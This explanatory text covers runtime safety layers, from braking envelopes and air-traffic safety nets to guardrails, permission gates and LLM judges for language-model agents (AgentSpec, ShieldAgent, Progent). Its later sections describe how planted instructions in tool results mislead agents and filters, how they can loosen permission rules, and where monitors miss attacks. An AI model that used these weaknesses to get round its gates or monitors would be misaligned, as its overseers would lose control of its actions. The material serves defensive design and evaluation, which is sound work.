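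A shield that checks only a short time ahead can also let an agent enter a state from which it cannot recover. Suppose a similar shield for the car checks one second ahead. At 22 metres from the wall and 20 metres per second, full braking would carry the car 16 metres in that second, so the shield finds no collision and lets the car continue. But the car needs 25 metres to stop, so it will hit the wall. To prevent this, the shield would have to check the car's path until it comes to a complete stop.

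The study also had a perfect model, because the shield made its predictions with the same emulator that ran the game. It could save the game, try an action and then restore the saved state. This is impossible on a real road, so the results show what a short look-ahead can achieve when its predictions are exact.

### Shields with a learned model

A learned model of the game can replace the emulator. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) uses DreamerV2, a system that learns to predict how a game will continue. The shield simulates possible futures in this model, and a second network predicts the safety cost of each simulated state. Other networks, called safety critics, estimate the cost beyond the simulated steps, so the shield can account for later dangers without a longer simulation. If the shield predicts a violation, it switches to a backup policy trained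 to keep the expected safety cost low.

This design no longer has an exact model or a verified fallback. The paper bounds the probability that the shield predicts a violation correctly, rather than guaranteeing that no violation will occur. The shield can miss a violation because of an error in the predicted future or the estimated cost, and the backup policy may fail even after a correct warning.

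*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda published in 2026, proposes a Simplex layer around vehicles and robots that use foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and image recognition. A monitor supervises the learned controller, and a verified controller outside the learned part takes over if necessary. Foundation models may help interpret a scene or draft a specification, but they do not control the machine directly, and other tools check their output wherever a formal specification exists. The paper reports no experiments of its own, so it does not show how well such a layer would work.

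### When the model or the sensors are wrong

Like the envelope itself, all these mechanisms depend on an accurate model. Suppose the car's brakes are worn and deliver only 6 metres per second squared instead of 8. The Simplex system still starts to brake at 26 metres, and the car hits the wall at about 9.4 metres per second (34 km/h). With the control-barrier filter, the car hits the wall at about 8.6 metres per second if α = 4 and at about 1.6 if α = 1. The guarantee fails for both values of α, but the impact is slower with the smaller one because the filter begins braking earlier.

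A robust control-barrier filter includes such deviations in its calculation. The designer specifies a range of possible disturbances, and the filter permits only actions that satisfy the condition for all of them. For example, a downhill slope of about 10 per cent accelerates the car by 1 metre per second squared, which leaves only 7 of its 8 metres per second squared of braking. The safe set therefore has to use *b* = 7, which reduces *h* at 30 metres from 80 to 20. If *w* is the effect of the slope, between −1 and 1, the condition becomes

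7 + *u* + *w* ≤ α/2.

The worst case is *w* = 1, so the car must satisfy 8 + *u* ≤ α/2. With α = 1, it must now brake at 7.5 metres per second squared or harder, instead of 6. With α = 4, it must brake at 6 or harder, whereas before it only had to avoid accelerating. Hobbs and colleagues note that when the disturbances form a suitable shape, such as this range from −1 to 1, the filter only needs to check the corners. The extra caution applies on flat roads too, unless the car can measure the slope reliably. If the slope is steeper than the assumed range, the guarantee no longer holds.

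Systems that simulate their fallback can make a similar allowance. They calculate every state the disturbances could lead to and check that all of them are safe. Another method, Justified Speculative Control, monitors whether the environment still behaves as the model assumes. As Könighofer and colleagues explain, the learned system may choose only actions proven safe while the model fits. When the model no longer fits, the system may also choose unproven actions, and training can encourage it to return to situations the model covers.

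None of these methods helps if the car does not detect the wall. Jackson and colleagues argue that a conventional monitor for a self-driving car cannot at once be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and prevent collisions across a wide range of conditions. For example, a monitor might use lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and brake whenever 10 per cent of the readings show something close. In a snowstorm, it may stop for snowflakes and still miss a motorcycle that accounts for only 5 per cent of the readings. Software that distinguishes snow from obstacles could solve both problems, but it may be too complex to verify.

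Their alternative, certified control, requires the driving software to submit evidence that each proposed action is safe. This evidence, called a certificate, contains selected sensor readings, such as those from laser beams that travelled far down the road without hitting anything. The sensor signs each reading cryptographically so that the software cannot forge it. The monitor then only has to check that the readings are genuine and cover the road densely enough to exclude an obstacle above a certain size. This check is simple even when suitable readings are difficult to find, as they may be in a snowstorm.

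Jackson and colleagues built the system on a model race car and formally verified the lidar check, but not a similar check for lane markings. The system still depends on working sensors. The car may also stop on an empty road if the driving software cannot gather enough evidence that the road is clear.

Auto GCAS has the same limits. According to AFRL, it relies on GPS and a digital terrain database. After a Taiwanese F-16 without the system crashed into the sea in 2026, a former F-16 instructor warned against blaming the crash on the system's absence. He explained in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) that Auto GCAS takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer and cannot act if that computer fails.

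The designers of Auto GCAS anticipated such failures and required the system not to start a manoeuvre when a supporting component has failed, because wrong position data could make it fly the aircraft into the ground. This is reasonable when a conscious pilot can keep flying. A driverless car has nobody to take over, so its fallback has to be able to stop the car without the failed component.

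## Safety nets, safety bags and safety cages: independent last-resort layers

A safety net is a last-resort layer that acts when the ordinary safeguards have failed. The term describes a role, so a warning tone, a Simplex switch or a shield could each be a safety net. Auto GCAS is one because a conscious pilot would normally pull up without it. If a car relied on the same kind of mechanism to stop at every red light, the mechanism would be part of the car's ordinary controls.

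### Safety nets in air traffic

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by planning their paths and instructing pilots, and safety nets catch some of the failures. *Explanatory Material on Ground Based Safety Nets* (2010), a policy document from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, defines a ground-based net as a function to which a service provider assigns "the sole purpose of monitoring the environment of operations" and giving timely alerts of increased risk. The national supervisory authority can ask the provider to declare this assignment. If the function is part of a larger system with other uses, the provider has to specify which part serves as the net. The same software could therefore be a safety net in one control centre and a planning aid in another.

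Ground-based nets warn controllers up to two minutes ahead, according to EUROCONTROL's *Safety Nets* (2017), a guide for service providers. Airborne nets warn pilots, usually no more than about 40 seconds ahead. The four ground-based nets at the top of this table are listed in the ATM Master Plan for European air traffic.

| Net | Danger | Who receives the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Short Term Conflict Alert (STCA) | Two aircraft may come closer than the permitted minimum | Controller |
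| Area Proximity Warning | An aircraft may enter airspace set aside for other traffic | Controller |
| Minimum Safe Altitude Warning | An aircraft may fly too low | Controller |
| Approach Path Monitor | An aircraft may leave the correct descent path to the runway | Controller |
| Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) | Two aircraft may collide | Pilot |
| Terrain Awareness and Warning System | An aircraft may hit the ground | Pilot |

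STCA only warns, and the controller decides what to do. ACAS also tells the pilot how to change the aircraft's rate of climb or descent, but the pilot normally has to carry out the manoeuvre. Both are therefore runtime assurance in NASA's sense, but not runtime enforcement.

AGAS's *ACAS* (2022), a text from a European air traffic safety group, describes the nets as a cascade in which the airborne net acts only if the controller and the ground-based nets have failed. However, EUROCONTROL warns that after a sudden manoeuvre, both kinds of net may alert at about the same time or in an unexpected order. A controller responding to STCA might then tell a pilot to descend just as the pilot receives an ACAS instruction to climb. AGAS therefore wants states to define the responsibilities of pilots and controllers during an ACAS alert, and a European research project described in CORDIS's *Enhanced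 Air and Ground Safety Nets* aims to reduce harmful interactions between the two systems.

The 2010 policy also limits reliance on ground-based nets. Controllers should not use a net to keep aircraft apart, and designers should not make it the only protection against a known hazard. Before introducing a net, the provider should show that separation stays within tolerable safety levels with and without it. One reason is risk compensation, in which people who feel better protected act less cautiously without meaning to. Another is that a net can fail unnoticed. A controller who then takes its silence to mean "no conflict" will misjudge the risk, so EUROCONTROL wants controllers to learn of failures as quickly as possible.

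### Safety bags and safety cages

IEC 61508, an international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, called a similar layer a "safety bag". The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety of Electrical/Electronic/Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Systems* (2009) reproduces the 2000 edition of the standard's part 7, which defines a safety bag as "an external monitor, implemented on an independent computer to a different specification". Its only purpose is to ensure that the main computer performs "safe, not necessarily correct, actions". A safety bag in the car would prevent it from hitting the wall but would not stop it from taking a wrong turn.

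The different specification matters as much as the separate computer. If the driving software and the safety bag shared a specification that assumed a braking rate of 8 metres per second squared, both would brake too late on ice, even if their programmers had followed it exactly. The definition requires the safety bag to keep the system out of unsafe states, but its weakness is that it allows either computer to bring the system back from a potentially hazardous state. A design that left recovery to the main computer would depend on the component that had just gone wrong.

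The second edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), replaced the first and may have renamed the safety bag. A training company's web page, Risknowlogy's *Diverse Monitor Techniques in Functional Safety*, cites the same clause of the 2010 edition but describes a "diverse monitor", which runs on the same computer as the main program, with its own specification, memory area and clock. The page mentions a version on a separate computer only as a related technique. A training page is weak evidence of a standard's wording, but an engineer who treats the two terms as equivalent could omit the second computer that a safety bag requires.

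Risknowlogy illustrates the idea with a pump that doses a chemical. Every 10 milliseconds, the main program proposes a flow rate. The monitor checks that the rate is not too high, has not risen too fast and is plausible given the measured flow, and that the message has arrived intact. If every check passes, the monitor allows the pump to run for one cycle. If any check fails, it turns the pump off. If the monitor itself freezes, a timer turns the pump off.

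"Safety cage" is a looser term, common in automated driving. It usually means a component that lets learned driving software steer and brake freely within fixed limits and overrides it when, for example, the gap to the car ahead becomes too small. Some researchers also use the term for a detector of unfamiliar camera images. The name suggests a boundary, like a safety envelope, but the component also includes a monitor and a way to intervene. Unlike the 2000 definition of a safety bag, the term does not imply a second computer. Ferreira and colleagues found several other names for safety monitors, including safety kernel, safety manager and emergency layer.

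### How SMOF designs a monitor

Engineers often choose a monitor's rules case by case, and many monitors can do little more than cut the power. The Safety Monitoring Framework (SMOF), which LAAS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* describes, computes the rules from a model instead. LAAS is a research laboratory in Toulouse. Applied to the car, the method works as follows:

1. **Hazard analysis.** Engineers go through the car's functions and ask what would happen if each went wrong in a typical way, such as braking too late, too weakly or not at all. From the dangerous cases they derive an invariant, a condition that must always hold. For the car, the distance to the wall must never be less than the stopping distance.
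2. **Warning states.** The tool finds the states that the car must pass through before it can violate the invariant. In this example, they are all states in which the car has less than 10 metres to spare. At 20 metres per second, they begin 35 metres from the wall.
3. **Interventions.** Engineers list what the monitor could do, when each intervention is possible and what effect it has.
4. **Search.** The tool tries assigning interventions to warning states, and discards groups of assignments as soon as it can rule them out. NuSMV, a program that checks every state of a finite model, tests whether an assignment is safe and permissive.

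The last step needs an efficient search because the number of assignments grows quickly. With four warning states and three interventions that the monitor can combine freely, each state has eight options, so there are 8⁴ = 4,096 assignments.

A monitor is permissive if the system can still do its job. LAAS gives the example of a mobile robot that must always be able to reach a state in which it moves. Engineers can write this as

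AG EF moving,

which means that from every reachable state, at least one possible continuation leads to a state in which the robot moves. Linear temporal logic cannot express this condition, because it describes what happens in a single run and not what else could have happened.

Four possible interventions show why the tool has to check both properties. The example assumes that the brakes respond at once.

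| Intervention in the warning states | Safe? | Permissive? |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid acceleration | No. At 20 m/s, the car uses up the spare 10 metres in half a second | Not worth checking |
| Brake fully and lock the brakes for good | Yes | No. The car can never move again |
| Brake fully until the car has more than 10 metres to spare | Yes | No. The car stops just under 10 metres from the wall and the brakes never release |
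| Brake fully, then allow only reversing until the car has more than 10 metres to spare | Yes | Yes |

The third intervention leaves the car stuck in the monitor's warning state, although it looks reasonable. During full braking, each metre travelled shortens the stopping distance by one metre, so the spare distance stays the same until the car stops.

When SMOF finds no solution, the general permissiveness requirement is often too strict, according to LAAS. Engineers can replace it with one that suits the application. Later extensions help them see why a safe set of rules is too restrictive and suggest further interventions, which for the car might include reversing. The researchers also tried a version based on games, like the shields described earlier, but dropped it because of its performance.

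Industrial partners have supplied several robots for work on SMOF, including one that maintains airports and one that feeds livestock. SMOF's proof covers only the model, so the monitor has no rule for a danger that the hazard analysis misses.

### When better driving software makes the car less safe

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested what happens to a monitor when the system it supervises improves. They trained driving software by reinforcement learning in the CARLA simulator and saved five versions at different stages of training. The safety monitor stayed the same throughout. It had its own lidar sensor and used no machine learning. It tracked objects in front of the car and triggered emergency braking when one was too close.

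Each version drove 2,400 simulated trips, 600 at each of four traffic levels. A trip ended when the car crashed or reached its destination. The researchers recorded each trip without the monitor, then replayed the same actions with it. During the replay, they let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash, to test whether it could prevent that particular crash. If it had been free to brake earlier, a false alarm might have slowed the car and prevented the dangerous situation by accident.

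The share of crashes that the monitor prevented is its coverage. Version 2 and version 5 were the safest without the monitor:

| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| | 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many pedestrians | 2 | 0.48 | 73% | 0.130 |
| | 5 | 0.32 | 54% | 0.147 |
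| Twice as many vehicles | 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| | 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 2 | 0.74 | 74% | 0.192 |
| | 5 | 0.55 | 60% | 0.220 |

Version 5 crashed less often than version 2 at every traffic level without the monitor, but more often at every level with it. The reversal was largest when the number of vehicles was doubled: version 5 had 26 per cent fewer crashes than version 2 without the monitor and 18 per cent more with it. In normal traffic, the monitored version 5 crashed only about 4 per cent more often, which could be chance. The monitor still helped every version, and the car with version 5 remained safer than the car with version 1.

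Terrosi and colleagues explain that the software had learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor handled well, so those that remained were more often too difficult for the monitor. This accounts for the lower coverage, but the rise in crashes needs a further explanation.

The following split is invented, but its totals match the results in normal traffic. Over 200 kilometres, version 2 would cause 100 crashes without the monitor and version 5 would cause 58. In this example, the monitor prevents 90 per cent of the easy crashes and 20 per cent of the difficult ones.

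| | Easy | Difficult | Crashes left with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2 | 80 | 20 | 8 + 16 = 24 |
| Version 5 | 31 | 27 | about 3 + 22 = 25 |

If training had only removed easy cases and left the 20 difficult ones unchanged, coverage would have fallen to about 63 per cent, but the car would have had only 19 crashes. The car becomes less safe only if the software also gets into more situations of a kind that the monitor handles badly. Developers could therefore look for types of near-crash that become more frequent after training, even when the total falls.

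The cars in the experiment were far more dangerous than any real product, which gave the researchers enough crashes to count. They trained the software only once, and their method did not allow for accidents caused by the monitor, such as a rear-end collision after unnecessary braking. They present the result as proof that the effect can occur and make no claim about how common it is.

The result also limits the benefit of keeping a verified runtime layer when engineers retrain the software. Retraining cannot break a Simplex switch's guarantee while its assumptions hold, but the software affects how often those assumptions fail. For example, a new version that drives faster in fog may meet more obstacles that the sensors detect too late.

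### Why two failure rates cannot simply be multiplied

Developers would like to test the driving software and the monitor separately, then calculate

accident rate = rate of dangerous situations × (1 − coverage).

This would require much less testing than measuring rare accidents of the complete car. The formula is correct if the coverage applies to the dangerous situations that this software creates, but coverage measured for an older version may not apply to them. Terrosi and colleagues calculated the crash rate that developers would predict for version 5 if they used the coverage measured for version 2. Averaged over the four traffic levels, the prediction would be 0.107 crashes per kilometre, 39 per cent lower than the rate of 0.174 calculated with version 5's own coverage.

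Even without retraining, the same conditions can make both parts fail. In this invented example, fog affects both a camera-based driver and a lidar-based monitor:

| Conditions | Share of situations | Software fails | Monitor fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.00025% |
| Fog | 1% | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Overall | 100% | about 0.1% | about 1% | about 0.025% |

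Multiplying the two parts' overall failure rates gives a joint failure rate of 1 in 100,000 situations. The actual rate is about 1 in 4,000, or 25 times as high, because both parts fail more often in the same types of weather. This happens even though they share no sensor or code and their failures are independent within each type of weather.

In general, if *p*ₛ and *p*ₘ are the probabilities that the software and the monitor fail in a given situation,

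*P*(both fail) = mean(*p*ₛ) × mean(*p*ₘ) + covariance(*p*ₛ, *p*ₘ).

The covariance is positive when both parts tend to fail in the same situations. It is negative when the monitor is strongest where the software is weakest, and the two then fail together less often than the product of their failure rates. Multiplying the two rates is correct only when the covariance is zero.

Running the safety layer on a separate computer removes some common causes of failure, such as a crashed processor, but does not make its failures independent of the main system's. According to the safety-bag standard's clause on diverse programming, having several teams write the same program separately does not prevent errors in interpreting the specification.

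EUROCONTROL describes ground-based and airborne nets as independent, and *ACAS/TCAS* (2022), an aviation safety letter, describes ACAS as independent of air traffic services. But both STCA and ACAS normally rely on aircraft transponders, which answer radio queries about identity and altitude, so a faulty transponder can weaken both. EUROCONTROL also estimates that nets can reduce risk by up to a factor of ten if providers implement and operate them properly. An airport's accident risk can't simply be divided by ten, because the reduction depends on which conflicts occur there. EUROCONTROL recommends continuous improvement because changes in the surroundings affect how well nets perform.

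### What still counts as a safety net

A layer that intervenes routinely has usually stopped being a safety net. EUROCONTROL states that nets should not change how controllers and pilots normally work. The 2010 policy recommends recording and analysing every case in which controllers use a net to keep aircraft apart or fit in more traffic. A useful test is whether the operation would still be tolerably safe with the layer switched off. If not, the layer is an ordinary safeguard. It may work well, but it needs the level of assurance expected of an ordinary safeguard, and there may be no further layer to act if it fails.

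The number of interventions alone does not show whether a layer is a last resort. A safety net that covers thousands of flights may issue alerts every day and still be a last resort for each flight. False alarms also matter. In the simulation by Terrosi and colleagues, the monitor's false-alarm rate was between 0.4 and 1 per cent. If that rate refers to simulation steps, which ran at ten per second, the monitor raised a false alarm in two to six steps per minute of driving. Some of these steps probably belonged to the same alarm, but a real car that braked for each alarm would be unusable, however rarely its software made a dangerous mistake.

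A content filter is not very independent if it uses the same language model as the assistant it checks. Ferreira and colleagues distinguish internal monitors, which are part of the learned model, from external ones, which act independently of it. Even if the filter runs as a separate program with its own instructions, it has the same training as the assistant and probably many of the same blind spots. If the assistant does not recognise a project's code name as confidential, the filter may not recognise it either. A sentence planted in a web page to mislead the assistant may also mislead the filter, unless the filter receives only the outgoing email.

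To measure how often such failures coincide, developers would have to test the filter on the leaks that this assistant actually attempts, because a general collection of harmful emails could make its coverage look higher than it is. Until they do, "second check" is a more accurate name for the filter.

The payment cap is easier to back up with a real safety net. The office could ask its bank to refuse any payment that takes the day's total above €1,200. The bank keeps its own records, runs its own software and does not read the assistant's emails. As long as the €1,000 check works, no payment reaches the bank's limit, so the office would know from a single refusal that the check had failed.

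## Guardrails for language-model agents: filters, permissions and action gates

A guardrail is a check on the inputs, outputs or tool calls of a language-model system. The term covers both filters for abusive language and programs that refuse bank transfers. Many earlier guardrails judged only text, so they could miss an assistant sending a confidential file to a stranger if it wrote nothing offensive. Chen, Kang and Li (2025) argue in *ShieldAgent* that such tools suit chatbots better than agents, whose harmful behaviour may emerge only over a series of actions.

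### Where each guardrail acts

In their survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) sort safeguards by the stage of an agent's work. Input filters act when the agent takes in information, and formal checks compare its plan with the constraints. Permission gates, runtime shields and sandboxes act when it uses tools. Anomaly detectors check the results afterwards, and tamper-evident logs cover every stage. Qi, Li and colleagues describe the classification as illustrative, since new risks and methods will appear.

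The table is based on the same idea but adds output filters and separates gates from permissions. It also applies each kind to the office assistant's cap of €1,000 a day.

| Guardrail | What it examines or limits | Can it enforce the payment cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Messages, files and web pages before the model reads them | No. The assistant can overspend after reading only harmless text |
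| Output filter | The model's answer to the user | No. A payment order goes to the bank, not to the user |
| Plan check | The steps the agent intends to take | Only if something holds the agent to the approved plan |
| Gate on tool calls | Each proposed email, payment or other call before it runs | Yes, if every payment passes through it |
| Permissions and sandboxes | The tools, files and accounts the agent can reach | Yes, if the assistant can use only an account that starts each day with €1,000 and receives no other money |

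Filters can enforce narrower rules. A filter that removes every attachment guarantees that the model reads none, but one that has to recognise dangerous text may miss some. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, ran three detectors of planted instructions on the AgentDojo attacks and found high rates of both misses and false alarms.

Plan checks have a different weakness. In an example from the same paper, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. At the start, the only step the agent can plan is finding the email, so there is no complete plan to check.

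Permissions do not require judging each action, but they can be crude. Shi and colleagues also tested a defence that removes every tool the task does not seem to need. It does not check how the agent uses the remaining tools, so it cannot let an assistant pay some recipients but not others. With this defence, the agent completed fewer tasks and more attacks succeeded than with Progent, which also checks the details of each call.

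### Why an instruction in a prompt is not enforcement

Writing "never pay out more than €1,000 a day" in the assistant's standing instructions may well make overspending rarer, but the instruction is not an enforcer, because it only influences what the system proposes. An enforcer has to keep the rule whatever the system proposes. With only this instruction in place, nothing would block a payment over the limit if the model added up the day's payments wrongly.

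Shi and colleagues point out that small changes in wording can change an agent's decision even when the meaning stays the same. They also used ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios, to test three defences based on prompts and text formatting. One told the agent to disregard all commands except the user's task. None of the three did much to reduce successful attacks.

Ferrando notes that a model's statement that an action is approved is not evidence of approval. A gate that requires the user's consent should read it from a source the model cannot write to, such as a button in the user's banking app.

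Moving the rule into a gate is still not enough by itself. Ferrando proves that a gate prevents every violation under four conditions:

- Every relevant action passes through the gate.
- The gate checks actions one at a time against the true record of completed ones.
- It rejects every action that would break the rule.
- A rejection, or a failure of the gate, stops the action.

The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose the assistant has paid €400 today and proposes two €500 payments at the same time. If two copies of the gate read the total before either payment is recorded, each calculates €900 and allows its payment. Both calculations are correct, but the total becomes €1,400.

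The fourth condition requires designers to decide what the gate does when the monitor crashes or answers too late. A "fail-open" gate lets actions through, so work continues without protection. A "fail-closed" gate blocks them, so an hour-long fault stops payments for an hour.

### One payment through AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing the rules of a gate. In their example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, the user's son. Such transfers are routine, but a new employee might also be called Bob. The rule has three main parts:

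- **Trigger:** `Transfer`, the event that activates the rule.
- **Check:** `!is_to_family_member`, where the exclamation mark means "not".
- **Enforce:** `user_inspection`, the response to a violation.

When the model proposes the transfer, AgentSpec intercepts the proposal inside LangChain, a software library for building agents, before the payment tool runs. The event matches the trigger, so AgentSpec evaluates the check, a short program that returns true or false. If the money is going to the son, the check returns false and the transfer goes ahead. If the check returns true, AgentSpec pauses the agent and asks the user whether to allow the transfer.

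A check that compares first names rather than account numbers would approve a transfer to the employee named Bob instead of the intended recipient. The language makes the rule easy to read, but the protection depends on the code for that check, which the rule mentions only by name.

A rule for the daily cap could use the same trigger, with a check that adds the proposed amount to the day's total. AgentSpec gives its checks the user's request and the history of the current run. If the assistant starts a new run after lunch, that history won't include the morning's payments, so the check would have to read them from the bank's records.

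AgentSpec can also stop the run, carry out a predefined action or ask the model to reconsider. Stopping gives the strongest guarantee. When the model reconsiders, it proposes a corrective action, which might also break a rule. Wang and colleagues describe re-evaluating the situation after each action, but their formal definition does not require checking the correction before it runs. Ferrando's proof covers replacement actions only if the gate checks them too.

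An action that matches no rule goes ahead. If the office connects a second payment tool, somebody has to write a trigger for it.

### What the AgentSpec experiments measured

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that write code, control a household robot or drive a car, but not on agents that make payments. People wrote the rules for the main experiments.

| Agent and tests | Without AgentSpec | With AgentSpec |
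|---|---|---|
| Code: 750 risky requests of 25 types | The agent tried to run code in 422 cases | The rules flagged 333 of the 422 |
| Robot: dangerous instructions of ten types | It carried out between 0 and 79%, depending on the type | It carried out none |
| Robot: safe instructions | It completed 58.6% | It completed 54.3% |
| Car: eight scenarios involving traffic violations, collisions or getting stuck | The car failed in the original scenarios | Every run complied |

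According to the paper's summary, AgentSpec prevented more than 90 per cent of unsafe code executions, but it flagged only 333 of 422 cases, or 79 per cent. The higher figure probably excludes 58 cases, from two types of request, in which the agent ran code without the intended flaw. Without them, the rate is 333 out of 364, or 91 per cent. Of the 31 remaining unflagged cases, 22 involve a single type of vulnerability.

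The researchers also acted as the user who inspects flagged code. They judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless and let them run. Without that review, about one block in six would have been a mistake. The code tests included no ordinary programming tasks, so they do not measure how often the rules would interrupt a developer's normal work.

The robot tests do measure how the rules affect safe tasks. Completion fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent, so the robot lost about 7 per cent of the safe tasks it would otherwise have completed. This seems a small loss for eliminating the dangerous actions, but Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks they were testing. The results therefore show that the language can express rules against known dangers, but provide little evidence about dangers that nobody thought to describe.

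Each check took an average of 2.8 milliseconds for code and 1.1 milliseconds for the robot, while complete runs took 25.4 and 9.8 seconds. Those figures leave out the time a user needs to inspect an action, which would usually be far longer.

Writing rules takes human effort, so Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write them. Its rules stopped 87 per cent of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the robot, Wang and colleagues report a precision of 95.6 per cent and a recall of 71 per cent. On the usual definitions, about one block in 23 was mistaken and 29 per cent of the dangerous instructions were not blocked. One passage instead gives 95.6 per cent as the share of risky cases stopped, which is what recall measures. One of the generated rules banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a houseplant.

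### ShieldAgent: rules from policy documents

Companies often have written policies, but in long documents that no gate can apply directly. Chen and colleagues designed ShieldAgent to turn such documents into rules. OpenAI's GPT-4o first extracts each policy with its definitions, scope and source reference, then translates the policy into temporal logic. For example, a policy from the software company GitLab becomes "if the data is confidential and the user is not authorised, do not delete it". Further steps split vague rules into more concrete ones and merge duplicates, and human experts may correct the result.

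ShieldAgent is an AI agent that supervises another agent. When the supervised agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the rules for that type of action. It uses search, classifiers and other tools to decide whether statements such as "the data is confidential" are true, and then checks whether the action complies with the rules.

A broken rule does not always lead to a block, because each rule has a weight that the system learns from examples. ShieldAgent uses the weights to calculate one probability for taking the action and another for not taking it. It allows the action if

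*P*(action) − *P*(no action) ≥ ε,

where the operator chooses ε. Suppose an email breaks one rule of weight θ and acting makes no difference to the other rules. The left side is then (1 − e^θ)/(1 + e^θ), which is −0.76 for a weight of 2 and −0.05 for a weight of 0.1. With ε = −0.1, ShieldAgent blocks the first email and allows the second, although both break a rule.

Chen and colleagues chose weights because some extracted rules may be inaccurate, and treating every rule as absolute could cause many false blocks. Weighting is a reasonable response to unreliable rules, but it gives up the strict enforcement that an office would want for its payment cap.

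In tests on 3,110 recorded runs of web agents, half of them unsafe according to the dataset's breakdown, ShieldAgent classified about 91 per cent of the runs correctly. It wrongly flagged 4.8 per cent of the safe runs and identified 90.1 per cent of the broken rules. If each test contained equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs, these figures imply that it missed about 13 per cent of the unsafe ones. It took between 31 and 34 seconds per run. GPT-4o, given the whole policy and asked for a verdict, took less than 7 seconds but was correct only 73 to 76 per cent of the time.

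In a live test on six websites, ShieldAgent checked each step the agent took and gave it feedback. The share of completed tasks that complied with policy rose from 46.8 to 65.3 per cent on a shopping site and from 22.8 to 50.7 per cent on GitLab, where almost half still broke a policy. The figures cover only completed tasks, so they do not show how many tasks failed because of the supervision.

### Progent: permissions that cannot grow unnoticed

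Progent gives an agent only the permissions that its current task requires. Its rules specify which tools the agent may call and with what arguments, such as the recipient of an email or the amount of a payment. Progent checks prohibitions before permissions and, unlike AgentSpec, blocks any call that matches no rule. When a call is blocked, the agent by default receives an error message and can try another way to finish the task.

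A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and may propose changes as the agent gathers more information. If the user asks the agent to pay this morning's invoice from a printing firm, the first rules might allow only a search for emails from that firm. After the agent finds the invoice, the model might propose also allowing a payment of up to €300 to the firm.

Progent does not rely on the model's judgement that this change is safe. It uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a logical formula, to look for a tool call that the new rules allow and the old ones do not. In symbols, it tests whether

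*A*(new rules) ⊆ *A*(old rules),

where *A* is the set of allowed calls. The payment permission adds calls, so it needs approval from the user or from a setting the user has chosen. If the model later reduces the limit from €300 to the €240 on the invoice, the set shrinks and Progent applies the change automatically. Shi and colleagues call this property "monotonic confinement". It guarantees that permissions never grow without approval, but not that the first set of rules was right.

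The guarantee does not cover the daily cap because Progent's conditions refer only to the arguments of a single call. A fixed rule can therefore limit each payment to €1,000 but not the day's total. After a payment of €400, the language model could lower the limit to €600, but the solver would also accept the rules if the limit stayed at €1,000, since they would add no new permissions. A reliable cap would need a separate counter for the day's total.

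Shi and colleagues tested Progent using GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the rules. The attack success rate fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on ASB. They report that protected agents completed at most marginally fewer legitimate tasks than unprotected agents when there was no attack, and more during attacks.

These headline results come from a setting that automatically approved every expansion, to simulate a careless user. They therefore measure how well GPT-4o wrote the rules and do not test the guarantee about approval. The initial rules, without updates, reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5 per cent. When a person reviewed the rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6 per cent of updates were expansions, so such reviews might be practical.

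Newer models resist more attacks on their own, so Progent prevents fewer. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, 6.8 per cent of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5 per cent with it. The drop from 39.9 per cent with GPT-4o therefore partly reflects that model's vulnerability.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that malicious text in a tool's result may lead the update mechanism to relax those rules. The solver addresses the second problem only if whoever approves expansions refuses the harmful ones. Shi and colleagues accept that mistaken approvals can weaken the protection. They also exclude harm done through the agent's text answers and attacks that need only the permissions the task requires.

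### Why private data is harder than a payment cap

A gate can add the value in a payment order's amount field to the day's total, and it can compare the address in an email's recipient field with an approved list. But an email has no field that indicates whether its text contains private data.

Whether an email contains confidential information can depend on facts outside the email. A company's quarterly revenue may be confidential on Monday and public on Tuesday. An AgentSpec rule can include a check called `contains_sensitive_info`, and ShieldAgent uses the statement `is_confidential_data`. In both cases the rule is exact, but something still has to determine whether the information is sensitive or confidential.

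Ray tested how well language models take the source of an instruction into account when they score the risk of a tool call. He built 123 pairs of tool calls in which the action and the instruction were word for word the same. In each pair, one instruction came from the user and the other from an untrusted source. A judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised call the higher risk score in 96.7 per cent of pairs (counting ties as half). A judge with 3 billion parameters did so in 56.1 per cent, little better than chance.

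Ray also ran an agent on AgentDojo 949 times without a gate and 949 times with each of two judges deciding which calls to block. The attacks were not limited to leaks of private data, but the results show what a judge's errors can cost:

| | No gate | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 4.7% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| Calls blocked | None | 12% | 78% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

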